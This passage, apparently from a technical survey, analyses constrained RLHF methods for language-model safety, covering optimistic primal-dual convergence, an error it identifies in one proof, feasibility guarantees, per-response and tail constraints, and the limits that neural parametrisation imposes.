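The second method is optimistic, meaning that at each step it predicts the next policy and multiplier, then makes the real update with gradients evaluated at the prediction. It needs no regularisation, so it converges to the true solution, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Besides Slater's condition, the theorem assumes that every state has a positive chance of being the starting state and that each state's visit frequency is the same under all optimal policies.

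The constant factor can be extremely close to 1. One example is a problem with 10 equally likely starting states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a slack of 0.3, with the theorem's one unspecified constant set to 1. Even under the most favourable assumption about which states policies visit, the theorem guarantees only that each step reduces the error by a fraction of about $4\times10^{-22}$, so halving the error could take more than $10^{21}$ steps.

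In the paper's experiment, the optimistic method converged geometrically at step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The largest exceeds the theorem's limit for any problem with at least two actions. The regularised method oscillated at first, then settled at a slightly lower reward. An older primal-dual method kept oscillating, and its last policy violated the constraint.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists both results as covering a single constraint, although Ding and colleagues say the results extend easily to several.

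### The optimistic primal-dual method

Li and colleagues brought optimism to constrained RLHF. The problem is easier in one respect, because a response to a prompt does not lead to a further state, and the KL penalty makes the Lagrangian strongly concave in the policy. Their method keeps an actual policy $\hat\pi_t$ and multiplier $\hat\lambda_t$, along with predictions $\pi_t$ and $\lambda_t$. Each step has four parts:

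1. Predict the policy by improving $\hat\pi_t$ for the previous predicted multiplier, $\lambda_{t-1}$.
2. Predict the multiplier by adjusting $\hat\lambda_t$ for the safety of the previous predicted policy, $\pi_{t-1}$.
3. Return to $\hat\pi_t$ and improve it for the new prediction, $\lambda_t$.
4. Return to $\hat\lambda_t$ and adjust it for the safety of the new prediction, $\pi_t$.

The last two parts produce the actual policy and multiplier for the next step:

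$$\hat\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\big\{L(\pi,\lambda_t) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)\big\}, \qquad \hat\lambda_{t+1} = \max\Big\{0,\ \hat\lambda_t - \frac{S(\pi_t)-b}{2\eta}\Big\}.$$

A larger $\eta$ means smaller steps. The policy update has an explicit solution, which resembles the Gibbs formula but blends the current policy with the reference policy:

$$\hat\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \hat\pi_t^{\,\eta/(\eta+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(\eta+\beta)}\;e^{(r+\lambda_t s)/(\eta+\beta)}.$$

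The theorem assumes Slater's condition, rewards of size at most $R_{\max}$ (with the threshold already subtracted from the safety reward), and a reference policy that gives every possible response a probability of at least $p_{\min}>0$. It also assumes that the policy can take any probabilities and that both updates are exact. For one constraint and $\eta = 3R_{\max}$, it states that

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)] + (\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t)^2 \;\le\; A\,\omega^{\,t-1}, \qquad \omega = \max\Big\{\frac{3R_{\max}}{3R_{\max}+\beta},\ \frac{50}{63}\Big\},$$

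where $A$ depends on the error at the start.

The penalty weight $\beta$ controls the stated rate. In the two-response example, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, so $\omega$ is 0.984 and the bound halves every 42 steps. With $\beta=0.01$, it halves every 208 steps.

The smallest reference probability does not appear in $\omega$. It enters through an upper bound on the multiplier,

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{2}{\xi}\Big(R_{\max} + \beta\log\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big),$$

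which limits how large the error at the start can be. A long response from a language model might have a probability of $10^{-1000}$. With $\beta=0.05$ and a slack of 0.3, the bound on $\lambda^*$ is then about 770, which sounds alarming but would add only about 800 steps at the stated rate. For neural policies, $1/p_{\min}$ does much more damage, because it multiplies an error that training does not remove.

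### An error in the proof

The stated rate is wrong, however. The proof relies on a lemma that gives a lower bound on the squared length of a sum of three vectors. Li and colleagues derive it by multiplying an inequality by $1-1/\delta$, which is negative for their choice of $\delta=3/4$, without reversing the inequality's direction. For example, −2, 1 and 1 add up to zero, but the lemma implies that the square of their sum is at least 1.03. The lemma is true if $\delta\ge1$, but then the argument no longer shows that the error in the multiplier shrinks.

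A small change to the two-response example gives a counterexample to the theorem. If the threshold is raised to 0.999 and the reference policy gives A with probability 0.001, the reference policy is still optimal, $\lambda^*$ is still 1, and all the assumptions hold. No policy can exceed the threshold by more than 0.001, so with $\eta=3$ a multiplier that starts at 2 falls by at most $0.001/6$ per step. After 100 steps it is still above 1.98, so the squared error is at least 0.96, while the theorem's bound is 0.22.

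The multiplier moves slowly here because changing it barely changes the policy's safety. Near the optimum, this sensitivity is the curvature of the dual function, $D''(\lambda^*)$. A correct geometric rate must depend on this curvature, but $\omega$ does not. This matters for language models because prompts with one dominant response add almost nothing to the curvature.

The inequality just before the faulty step appears sound, and it implies a weaker result, that the KL divergences from $\pi^*$ to the successive policies add up to at most a constant divided by $\beta$. The divergence of the last policy therefore tends to zero, but the argument no longer gives a rate for it. The best of the first $T$ policies has a divergence of at most order $1/(\beta T)$. In the original example, with a threshold of 0.7, the stated rate does hold near the optimum, where the squared error shrinks by a factor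 of about 0.972 per step.

### Whether plain primal-dual training fails

Li and colleagues motivate optimism with the bilinear game. They argue that standard primal-dual methods may also fail to converge in constrained RLHF, and support this with a simulation of the two-response example. With both step sizes set to 0.6, the standard method oscillated and the optimistic one converged. But the bilinear game has no KL penalty, and the failure of simultaneous updates there doesn't carry over to alternating ones. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, separates these effects by tracking small errors near the optimum.

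Let $x$ be the difference between the policy's log-odds of giving A and the reference policy's, and let $y=\lambda-1$. Both are zero at the optimum. Near it, a change of $x$ in the log-odds changes the probability of A by $0.3\times0.7\,x = 0.21x$. With a policy step $\alpha$ and a multiplier step $\kappa$, simultaneous updates give

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha\beta)\,x_t - \alpha y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.21\,\kappa\, x_t.$$

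The term $-\alpha\beta x_t$ comes from the KL penalty and pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. The eigenvalues of this system are complex, so the errors rotate. The modulus of the eigenvalues is the factor by which the errors grow or shrink per step, and its square is the determinant:

$$1 - \alpha\beta + 0.21\,\alpha\kappa.$$

With $\alpha=\kappa=0.6$ and $\beta=0.05$, this is 1.0456 and the modulus is 1.023. Simultaneous updates therefore spiral outward, as in the paper's simulation.

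If the multiplier update uses the new policy instead, $x_{t+1}$ replaces $x_t$ in the second equation. The last term of the determinant then cancels, leaving $1-\alpha\beta = 0.97$. With the same step sizes, the modulus is now 0.985, so the errors spiral inward.

The linear calculation describes only small errors, so the table below also gives results from iterating the full nonlinear updates. Each run starts from the reference policy with $\lambda=0$ and a policy step of 0.6. The last column gives the highest probability of A in the first two swings.

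| Updates | Multiplier step | Modulus, $\beta=0.05$ | Modulus, $\beta=0$ | Peaks of $p$, $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.6 | 1.023 | 1.037 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| Simultaneous | 0.2 | 0.998 | 1.013 | 0.94, 0.84 |
| Policy first, then multiplier | 0.6 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.75, 0.62 |
| Optimistic | 0.6 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.67, 0.40 |

In the first row, the swings stop growing only because the multiplier can't fall below zero. The run settles into a cycle of about 30 steps, with the probability of A moving between less than 1% and about 82%. The average over a cycle is 28%, which meets the constraint and is only two points below the best permitted value. An average-iterate bound could therefore look excellent for this run, even though more than a third of its policies violate the constraint. A developer who stopped at the peak of the cycle would deploy a policy that gives the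 unsafe response about four times in five.

The second row shows what a smaller step does. Simultaneous updates converge near the optimum when the determinant is below 1, which means

$$\kappa < \frac{\beta}{0.21} \approx 0.24.$$

The policy step cancels out of this condition. With many prompts and responses, the average variance of the safety reward at the optimum replaces 0.21, so the limit on $\kappa$ is $\beta$ divided by that variance, or $1/D''(\lambda^*)$. The step size that Latham and Moharrami use for exact dual descent, 0.2 in this example, never exceeds this limit. Errors shrink by only about 0.2% per step, though.

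The two modulus columns show that, under every scheme, the KL penalty multiplies the errors at each step by a factor roughly 1.5% smaller than without it. This makes alternating updates converge instead of circling within a bounded region, but it does not keep simultaneous updates with the larger multiplier step from diverging. A weaker penalty reduces the factor less and also lowers the limit on $\kappa$.

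Optimism mainly speeds up convergence here. Its errors shrink by about 6% per step, compared with 1.5% for updating the policy first, so the swings fall below one percentage point after about 65 steps instead of about 250. Each optimistic step computes two policy updates, which halves the advantage in total computation. The optimistic method also converges without a KL penalty, unlike either plain scheme. Ding and colleagues' penalty on the multiplier could also stabilise simultaneous updates, but at these step sizes it would need a $\tau$ of about 0.1, and the final policy would then violate the constraint by about 0.1.

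The claim that plain primal-dual training fails is therefore too broad. In this example, it fails when it updates the policy and multiplier simultaneously with a large multiplier step. It converges when it updates the multiplier after the policy, which is the order in Li and colleagues' common framework for existing constrained RLHF methods. Practical methods may still not converge, because the calculation assumes exact measurements of safety and a policy that can take any probability. Safe RLHF also uses a moving average of the cost, which delays the signal to the multiplier and probably makes oscillation more likely.

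### The language-model experiment

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a language model. They started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, used the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released, and trained on about 27,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They set the policy's learning rate to $5\times10^{-5}$ and the multiplier's step size to 0.5, aggressive values that they say they chose to make the plain method unstable. The optimistic method's final policy met the safety constraint, while the plain method's safety got worse. The optimistic method also had higher average helpfulness and safety scores at evaluation.

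The experiment shows that the optimistic method tolerates steps that are too large for the plain one. The paper doesn't compare the methods at smaller step sizes, so it doesn't show that the plain method fails at those a careful developer would choose. The evaluation also used the proxy reward and safety models, so it measures how well the methods optimise those proxies, not what people would think of the responses.

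The method in this experiment was simpler than the one in the theorem. The policy update was ordinary proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy moves at each step. Only the multiplier update was optimistic. In place of the latest gradient $g_t$, it used

$$2g_t - g_{t-1},$$

which extrapolates the recent trend in the measured safety one step ahead. In the two-response example, adding this extrapolation to simultaneous updates with both step sizes at 0.6 lowers the modulus from 1.023 to 0.987. Updating the multiplier after the policy achieves almost the same, 0.985, because the multiplier then responds to the new policy's actual safety and has no need to predict it. If the plain method in the experiment used simultaneous updates, a change of order might have removed much of the instability at no extra cost.

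## Guarantees that the constraint is actually met

Latham and Moharrami prove a violation bound for dual descent that allows a shortfall of $\varepsilon_s$, the error bar on the fitted safety reward, however long training lasts. Vaswani and colleagues call this kind of guarantee relaxed feasibility. Strict feasibility requires $S(\hat\pi) \ge b$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### Raising the threshold

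The usual way to get a strict guarantee is to train against a higher threshold than the one that matters. The fitted safety $\hat S$ and the true safety $S$ of any policy differ by at most $\varepsilon_s$, so

$$\hat S(\pi) \ge b + \varepsilon_s \quad\text{implies}\quad S(\pi) \ge b.$$

The error bar has to hold for all policies at once, because training chooses the policy using the same data used to fit the reward. Latham and Moharrami's error bar meets this requirement because it bounds the error in the reward's weights rather than in one policy's score.

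In the two-response example, suppose that $\varepsilon_s = 0.05$. Comparisons don't determine the zero of the safety scale, so suppose also that separate labels have fixed it to this accuracy. The threshold rises to 0.75. If the fitted reward is exact, the best policy gives A with probability 0.25 instead of 0.30, and the objective falls by 0.0503. This is slightly more than the multiplier times the margin, $1 \times 0.05$, because the multiplier rises to 1.013 as the threshold goes up.

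The fitted reward can also overstate or understate the safety of both responses. The table shows the worst cases for three thresholds when this error is 0.05.

| Threshold used in training | Probability of A if safety is overstated | Violation | Probability of A if safety is understated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.101 |

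Raising the threshold by one error bar, $\varepsilon_s$, shifts that much risk from the constraint to the objective. With a strict guarantee, the performance gap can reach about twice the multiplier times $\varepsilon_s$. Half of this comes from the margin and half from a fitted reward that was already too pessimistic.

### The conservative bisection

Latham and Moharrami turn this idea into an algorithm that searches for the multiplier from the safe side.

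1. Raise the threshold to $b + \varepsilon_s$. If the best policy at $\lambda = 0$ already meets it under the fitted reward, return that policy.
2. Otherwise, take the policy that always gives the response with the highest fitted safety. If even this policy does not clear the raised threshold, stop and report that no policy could be certified.
3. Use this policy's slack to compute a ceiling $R$ on the multiplier. The Gibbs policy at $R$ is sure to meet the raised threshold, so start with the interval from 0 to $R$.
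4. Test the Gibbs policy at the midpoint. If it falls short, make the midpoint the new lower end, and if not, make it the new upper end. Repeat $T$ times and return the policy at the upper end.

The policy at the upper end of the bisection interval always meets the raised threshold, so the returned policy meets the true threshold whenever the error bars hold. Unlike with dual descent, this is true after any number of steps, so stopping the bisection early reduces only helpfulness.

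The theorem bounds that cost. After $T$ halvings, the interval has length $R\,2^{-T}$. Fitted safety changes by at most $L$ per unit of the multiplier, so the returned policy is safer than it needs to be by at most $LR\,2^{-T}$. Each unit of unnecessary safety costs at most $R$ in the objective. Together with the errors in the fitted rewards, this gives

$$0 \le G(\hat\pi) \le \min\Big\{2\varepsilon_r,\; \frac{\varepsilon_r^2}{2\beta}\Big\} + 2R\,\varepsilon_s + LR^2\, 2^{-T}.$$

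The gap can't be negative here, because the policy truly meets the constraint.

In the example with exact fitted rewards and $\varepsilon_s = 0.05$, the ceiling $R$ is 3.83 and the last term starts at 73. It halves with each step, so it falls below 0.01 after 13 steps. The actual search does better, and after ten steps it returns a policy that gives A with probability 0.246, when the raised threshold would allow 0.25.

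Even if the helpfulness reward is known exactly, the full bound for that policy is 0.45, which is useless because no safe policy in the example has a gap above 0.318. The proof also gives a tighter certificate by replacing the ceiling $R$ with the multiplier from the search, and the worst-case excess safety with the measured value. This certificate is 0.106, close to the worst case in the table. A developer can compute it at each step and stop when more steps would barely reduce it.

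Each bisection step checks whether the midpoint policy's expected safety score clears the raised threshold. The difference between the two is small, so Latham and Moharrami assume that expected safety scores are known exactly. If the scores were estimated from samples, a single wrong comparison could put an unsafe policy at the upper end of the interval.

The algorithm may also stop at step 2, which means the data can't show that any policy meets the constraint, though one may still exist. This can't happen if the true slack is more than $2\varepsilon_s$. In the example the slack is 0.3, so an error bar below 0.15 is enough.

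Latham and Moharrami did not run this algorithm on the PKU-SafeRLHF data, but their published figures imply that it would have returned no policy. The certified error bar of 232 is larger than any reward possible under the fit, so no policy could have met the raised threshold.

### Testing the trained policy on new prompts

Another approach is to leave training unchanged and check the resulting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test to Safe RLHF. The method follows the Seldonian framework, in which an algorithm may return no solution if it can't show that a constraint holds.

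The method first splits the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, it replaces the average safety score with a pessimistic version, the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation:

$$\text{mean}(\hat s) - K\,\text{sd}(\hat s) \ge b.$$

The factor $K$ grows when the training batches or the test set are small. Chittepu and colleagues inflate $K$ beyond the usual statistical margin because training evaluates many policies on the same prompts and can end with one that looks safe on those prompts but is not safe in general. This step makes the trained policy more likely to pass the test that follows, but the proof of safety does not depend on it.

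For the test, the policy answers each of $m$ held-out prompts once, and a learned cost model scores the answers. The method returns the policy only if

$$\text{mean}(\hat s) - t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\text{sd}(\hat s)}{\sqrt m} \ge b,$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's $t$ distribution, about 1.28 for $\delta = 0.1$ and a large test set. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". (The printed algorithm compares the costs with zero even when the threshold is stricter than that, so it matches the stated constraint only for a threshold of zero. This is probably a slip in the write-up.)

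Their theorem is

$$\Pr\big(\hat S(\hat\pi) \ge b \;\text{ or No Solution Found}\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The proof is a few lines long because the test prompts were not used in training, so standard statistics for a sample mean apply. It works for any network and does not require coverage, Slater's condition or a convergent algorithm. It assumes that the average score on the test set follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the scores be bounded.

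For the two-response example with 4,000 test prompts and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is about 0.009 with the $t$ distribution and 0.017 with Hoeffding's inequality. A policy exactly at the threshold would pass the $t$-based test one time in ten. To pass it nine times in ten, a policy would need an expected safety of about 0.718, so it could give A with probability 0.282 instead of 0.30. The loss of helpfulness is small if training can reach that target accurately.

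The theorem limits the probability that the method returns an unsafe policy, not the probability that a returned policy is unsafe. If training always produced policies just below the threshold, few would pass, but every policy that passed would be unsafe. The theorem also covers only a single attempt. At $\delta = 0.1$, a developer who retrains after each failure, with new test prompts each time, could have a 65% chance of passing at least one unsafe policy in ten attempts. The theorem does not bound the performance gap either, since a method that never returned a policy would satisfy it.

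#### The experiments

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To measure the failure rate, they ran 30 trials with the smallest model, using $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 training examples each. Every policy passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set. With no failures in 30 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 9.5%, which is barely enough to support the promised 10%. But no policy needed to be rejected, so the trials show that training produced safe policies by this measure and provide little evidence about whether the test catches unsafe ones.

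They also compared their method with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, using a three-billion-parameter model, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. Their method met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF met only the three loosest. They did one run per threshold, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate.

In all these results, "safe" means safe according to the learned cost model. No people judged the final responses. Instead, GPT-4o-mini compared the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts. For one model, it preferred the new method's answers on harmlessness 46% of the time and Safe RLHF's 29% of the time, and the rest were ties. The theorem does not cover these comparisons.

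The theorem therefore leaves out $\varepsilon_s$, the error that the conservative bisection is designed to cover. Chittepu and colleagues also fit the cost model to comparisons alone, without the absolute harm labels that Dai and colleagues use to set the zero of the cost scale. An average cost below zero therefore has no fixed meaning in terms of harm, even if the test establishes it with high confidence.

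But the proof does not require a learned cost model. If annotators labelled the policy's answers to the test prompts directly, the same argument would bound the true rate of answers that annotators judge harmful, with no reward error. With 4,000 labels, Hoeffding's inequality would again give a margin of 0.017. The bound would hold only for prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts, a limit that Chittepu and colleagues note for their own guarantee. Users who rephrase harmful requests to avoid a refusal would change that distribution.

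### What an average permits

Even under a strict guarantee on expected safety, a mixture of easy and difficult prompts can permit surprisingly many harmful answers. Suppose half of the prompts are harmless, so that every answer to them has a safety of 1, and the other half look like the running example. With a threshold of 0.7, the constraint is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12\,(1-p) \ge 0.7,$$

which allows $p \le 0.6$. Adding the harmless prompts has doubled the permitted rate of unsafe answers to the risky ones. If only 30% of the prompts were risky, the model could give the unsafe answer to every one of them and still meet the constraint.

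Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term safety compensation for when very safe answers offset harmful ones under a constraint on average cost. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, where a positive cost means unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint although one answer is harmful. Learned costs have no natural lower limit, so a model can also offset harmful answers by making safe answers even more cautious.

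They show that this happens in training too. They began with a model whose average cost on the training prompts was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe according to the same cost model. Training with Safe RLHF barely reduced the number of unsafe answers, because the constraint was already satisfied.

One remedy is a separate constraint for each category of prompts. In the example with harmless and risky prompts, this would restore the limit of $p \le 0.3$ on the risky ones. Latham and Moharrami extend their certificates to several constraints, with one multiplier for each. There must be a single policy that satisfies all the constraints with slack, and the gap bound then sums the safety errors of the constraints, each weighted by its multiplier. Their convergence rates for dual descent and bisection do not carry over, because both proofs rely on searching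 along a line.

### A constraint on every response

Peng and colleagues go further and require every response to every prompt to be safe, the condition that Dai and colleagues had given up as too hard to enforce. Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), measures the shortfall of each response separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max\{0,\; b - s(x,y)\}\big] = 0.$$

A response that is safer than necessary counts as zero here, so it can't offset an unsafe one. The average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so this single equation is equivalent to the full set of constraints.

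Their theorem shows that the per-response problem has the same solution as a min-max problem in which a weight $\lambda$ multiplies the average shortfall. It does not show that RePO converges to this solution, and it does not bound the performance gap or the shortfall of the trained policy.

The theory of the earlier methods doesn't close this gap. The average shortfall can't be negative, so no policy satisfies the constraint strictly. Slater's condition therefore fails for this form of the problem, and a finite optimal multiplier may not exist. In the running example, a threshold of 0.7 on every response rules out A completely. With $\lambda = 2$, the Gibbs policy gives A about 0.014% of the time, and a larger $\lambda$ lowers this rate but never to zero. Accordingly, $\lambda$ in RePO can only rise during training, and the practical version caps it.

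An ordinary language model also gives some probability to every string of text, so it can't satisfy the constraint literally if any string is harmful. A realistic aim is to keep the share of unsafe responses small, and the experiments are encouraging on that measure. The table gives results for Alpaca-7B, with costs converted to safety scores so that zero is the threshold.

| Training | Average safety score | Safe responses, by the cost model | Safe responses, by GPT-4o |
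|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | 8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | 13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

Safe RLHF and RePO both meet the threshold on average by a wide margin, with similar averages, but 9.4% of responses are unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with 3.9% under RePO. RePO also increased average helpfulness by 1.01 over the starting model, while Safe RLHF reduced it by 0.71.

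The cost model in the third column also supplied RePO's training signal, so it probably overstates the method's safety. GPT-4o judged answers to a different set of prompts, many of them deliberately malicious or controversial, and rated 28% of RePO's answers unsafe. The difference between the two columns could come from the harder prompts, the cost model's errors or both.

### A constraint on the tail

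A constraint can also apply to the average safety of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses, which is called conditional value-at-risk in finance. In the running example, requiring this average to be at least 0.7 means $p \le 0.3\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the policy may give the unsafe answer at most 3% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the constraint applies to the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, it becomes the per-response rule.

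Much of the theory for averages still applies, because the tail average has a convenient formula:

$$\max_c\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[c - \frac{1}{\alpha}\max\{0,\; c - s(x,y)\}\Big].$$

For a fixed $c$, the expression in brackets is another safety reward, so the constraint on its expectation is an ordinary one, with a Gibbs policy and a convex dual function. Slater's condition can hold again, because a policy that always gives B meets the constraint with slack. A policy that meets the constraint for even one value of $c$ also meets the tail constraint, so one can search over $c$ separately.

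However, the new reward can vary over a range $1/\alpha$ times as wide. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the upper bound on the curvature of the dual function rises from 5 to 500 in the running example, so the policy's behaviour may be far more sensitive to the multiplier. The Hoeffding margin for a test with 4,000 prompts rises from 0.017 to 0.17. Rare failures are hard to certify because few test responses carry information about them.

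### What strict feasibility costs in data

In the constrained reinforcement learning problems that Vaswani and colleagues study, strict feasibility multiplies the number of samples needed in the worst case by a factor of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\xi^2}$$

compared with relaxed feasibility, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\xi$ is the slack. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\xi = 0.3$, this is about 1,100.

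The factor comes from tightening the threshold. The multiplier can be as large as about $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, so a margin of $\Delta$ can reduce the reward by $\Delta/((1-\gamma)\xi)$. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, the margin must be at most about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\xi$, and the learner has to estimate expected safety to that accuracy. The number of samples needed grows as the inverse square of that accuracy. For relaxed feasibility, the same algorithm instead lowers the threshold by $3\varepsilon/8$, so that the true optimum still looks feasible despite the estimation error.

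The pattern recurs in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers learners that must explore an environment in episodes of $H$ steps, and its bounds for strict and relaxed feasibility differ by a factor of $H^2/\xi^2$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers problems where reward is a long-run average. It raises the threshold by $\varepsilon\xi/32$, and the number of samples it needs grows as $1/(\varepsilon^2\xi^2)$.

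None of these results concerns preference data, but lowering the threshold also works in Latham and Moharrami's proof. If dual descent uses $b - \varepsilon_s$ as its threshold, the safety error disappears from the gap bound, and the violation is at most $2\varepsilon_s$ plus the optimisation error (first row of the table of thresholds above).

In the running example with that change, suppose that the helpfulness reward is known, training runs to convergence, and the gap must be at most 0.05. Under the relaxed standard, which accepts a violation of 0.05, an error bar of 0.025 is enough. For strict feasibility, the theorem requires $2R\varepsilon_s \le 0.05$, and since $R$ is about 3.3 here, the error bar must be below about 0.0076. By the bound that required 514,000 comparisons for an error bar of 0.05, the relaxed standard requires about 2 million comparisons and the strict one about 22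 million, a ratio of about 11, which is close to $1/\xi^2$.

Most of this difference arises because the ceiling $R$ is higher than the true multiplier, which is 1. With 2 million comparisons, the conservative bisection would already return a policy that meets the constraint, and the certificate computed from its final multiplier would limit the gap to about 0.05. Guaranteeing the strict standard in advance takes many comparisons, but on a problem with a small multiplier, meeting it may take only slightly more than meeting the relaxed one.

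## When the policy is a neural network: error that training does not remove

Most of the convergence proofs above assume that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses to each prompt. A neural network has less freedom because the same weights determine its responses to every prompt, so a change that improves one response can make another worse. As a result, the network may be unable to produce the optimal constrained policy, and a search over multipliers may miss even the best policy it can produce.

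The proofs work with all probability distributions because that set is convex. Choosing at random between two policies gives another policy, whose expected safety is the average of the two and whose penalised objective is at least the average. A network made by averaging the weights of two networks generally doesn't behave like a random choice between them.

### One parameter for two prompts

Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has an unsafe response A ($s=0$) and a safe response B ($s=1$). On the first prompt, A is helpful ($r=1$) and B is not ($r=0$), as in the running example. On the second, neither response is helpful, so A has no advantage. The reference policy gives A 10% of the time on the first prompt and 50% of the time on the second. As before, $b=0.7$ and $\beta=0.05$. The network has a single adjustable weight $\theta$, which adds the same amount to the log-odds of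 A on both prompts.

The optimal constrained policy gives A 60% of the time on the first prompt and almost never on the second. The network can't represent this policy. Raising A to 60% on the first prompt multiplies its odds by 13.5, which also makes A 93% likely on the second prompt, where it is useless and unsafe. The best policy the network can represent within the constraint is the reference policy, at $\theta = 0$.

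| Policy | Probability of A, first prompt | Probability of A, second prompt | Expected safety | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all distributions | 0.60 | almost 0 | 0.70 | 0.264 |
| Best permitted policy of the network | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.050 |
| Network's best policy for $\lambda$ just above 0.445 | almost 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | −0.020 |
| Network's best policy for $\lambda$ just below 0.445 | 0.999 | almost 1 | 0.001 | 0.425 |

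The policies the network can represent do not form a convex set. An equal mixture of "always A" and "always B" would give A half the time on both prompts, but the only network that gives A half the time on the second prompt gives it 10% of the time on the first.

Strong duality fails here even though Slater's condition holds (a very negative $\theta$ gives a slack of almost 0.3). Let $D_\Theta(\lambda)$ be the largest value of the Lagrangian the network can reach. As $\lambda$ passes 0.445, the maximizing policy jumps from almost always giving A to almost never giving it, and the slope of $D_\Theta$ jumps from −0.70 to +0.30 without passing through zero. The minimum of $D_\Theta$ is 0.114, but the network's best permitted policy has an objective of only 0.050 and doesn't maximize the Lagrangian for any multiplier.

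Choosing randomly between the last two networks in the table, with a 30% chance of using the unsafe one, would meet the threshold and give an average objective of 0.114. An average-iterate guarantee could therefore hold despite this failure, just as it could hold despite the cycling described earlier.

A non-convex set of policies doesn't always cause this problem. Suppose both rewards are linear in some features, and the network can multiply the reference probabilities by the exponential of any linear function of the same features. The set of these policies is not convex, but it includes the Gibbs policy for every multiplier, so strong duality holds. The problem depends on how close the network can get to the Gibbs policies. In the two-prompt example, a second weight that acted on only one prompt would be enough to avoid it.

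### Searching for the multiplier with the network in the loop

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, let the network's limits influence the choice of multiplier. Their method alternates between training the network to maximise the Lagrangian for the current multiplier and updating the multiplier by dual descent. Du and colleagues describe it as a multi-shot version of Huang and colleagues' one-shot method, which fixes the multiplier before training on the assumption that the model can match the Gibbs policy.

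A small change to the two-prompt example shows why repetition can help. If the reference policy gives A 30% of the time on both prompts, the network always gives A equally often on both. These policies now form a convex set, so strong duality holds for the network. The one-shot calculation, which assumes that the model will treat the two prompts differently, gives a multiplier of 0.94. The network trained with that multiplier almost never gives A, and its objective is −0.018. Dual descent on the network itself lowers the multiplier to 0.5 because the network is safer than necessary. The network then meets the threshold exactly, with an objective of 0.15.

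In the original two-prompt example, the same procedure never converges. Each unsafe network raises the multiplier and each overcautious one lowers it, so training keeps switching between the networks in the last two rows of the table.

Zhang and colleagues compare the highest objective over all distributions with the lowest dual value over network weights. They then bound the objective and constraint errors of the trained policies when the multiplier is nearly optimal. They conclude that the method can find an optimal constrained policy up to a parametrisation gap, which is the error that arises because the network cannot represent every policy.

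Bounds of both kinds follow from the formulas for the dual function given earlier. (The derivation below is not taken from their paper.) For any policy, the Lagrangian is $D(\lambda)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from that policy to the Gibbs policy $\pi_\lambda$. Maximising it over the weights therefore means finding the network closest to $\pi_\lambda$:

$$D_\Theta(\lambda) = D(\lambda) - \beta\,\kappa(\lambda), \qquad \kappa(\lambda) = \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)].$$

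The quantity $\kappa(\lambda)$ is one way to define the parametrisation gap. Let $\lambda_\Theta$ be the multiplier that minimises $D_\Theta$. Under Slater's condition, $D$ has its lowest value, $J(\pi^*)$, at $\lambda^*$. Comparing the two functions at each other's minimisers gives

$$\beta\,\kappa(\lambda^*) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - D_\Theta(\lambda_\Theta) \;\le\; \beta\,\kappa(\lambda_\Theta).$$

In the two-prompt example, the three quantities are 0.023, 0.150 and 0.223. The second, 0.150, is the difference between two optimal values and doesn't bound the error of any single network. The best permitted network falls short of $J(\pi^*)$ by 0.214, which is the sum of 0.150 and a duality gap of 0.064.

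A second pair of bounds covers an individual network. Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained network, $\hat\lambda$ its multiplier, and $k$ the KL divergence from $\hat\pi$ to $\pi_{\hat\lambda}$. If safety rewards span a range of $w$, then

$$G(\hat\pi) \le \beta k + \hat\lambda\,\big(S(\hat\pi)-b\big), \qquad V(\hat\pi) \le V(\pi_{\hat\lambda}) + w\sqrt{k/2}.$$

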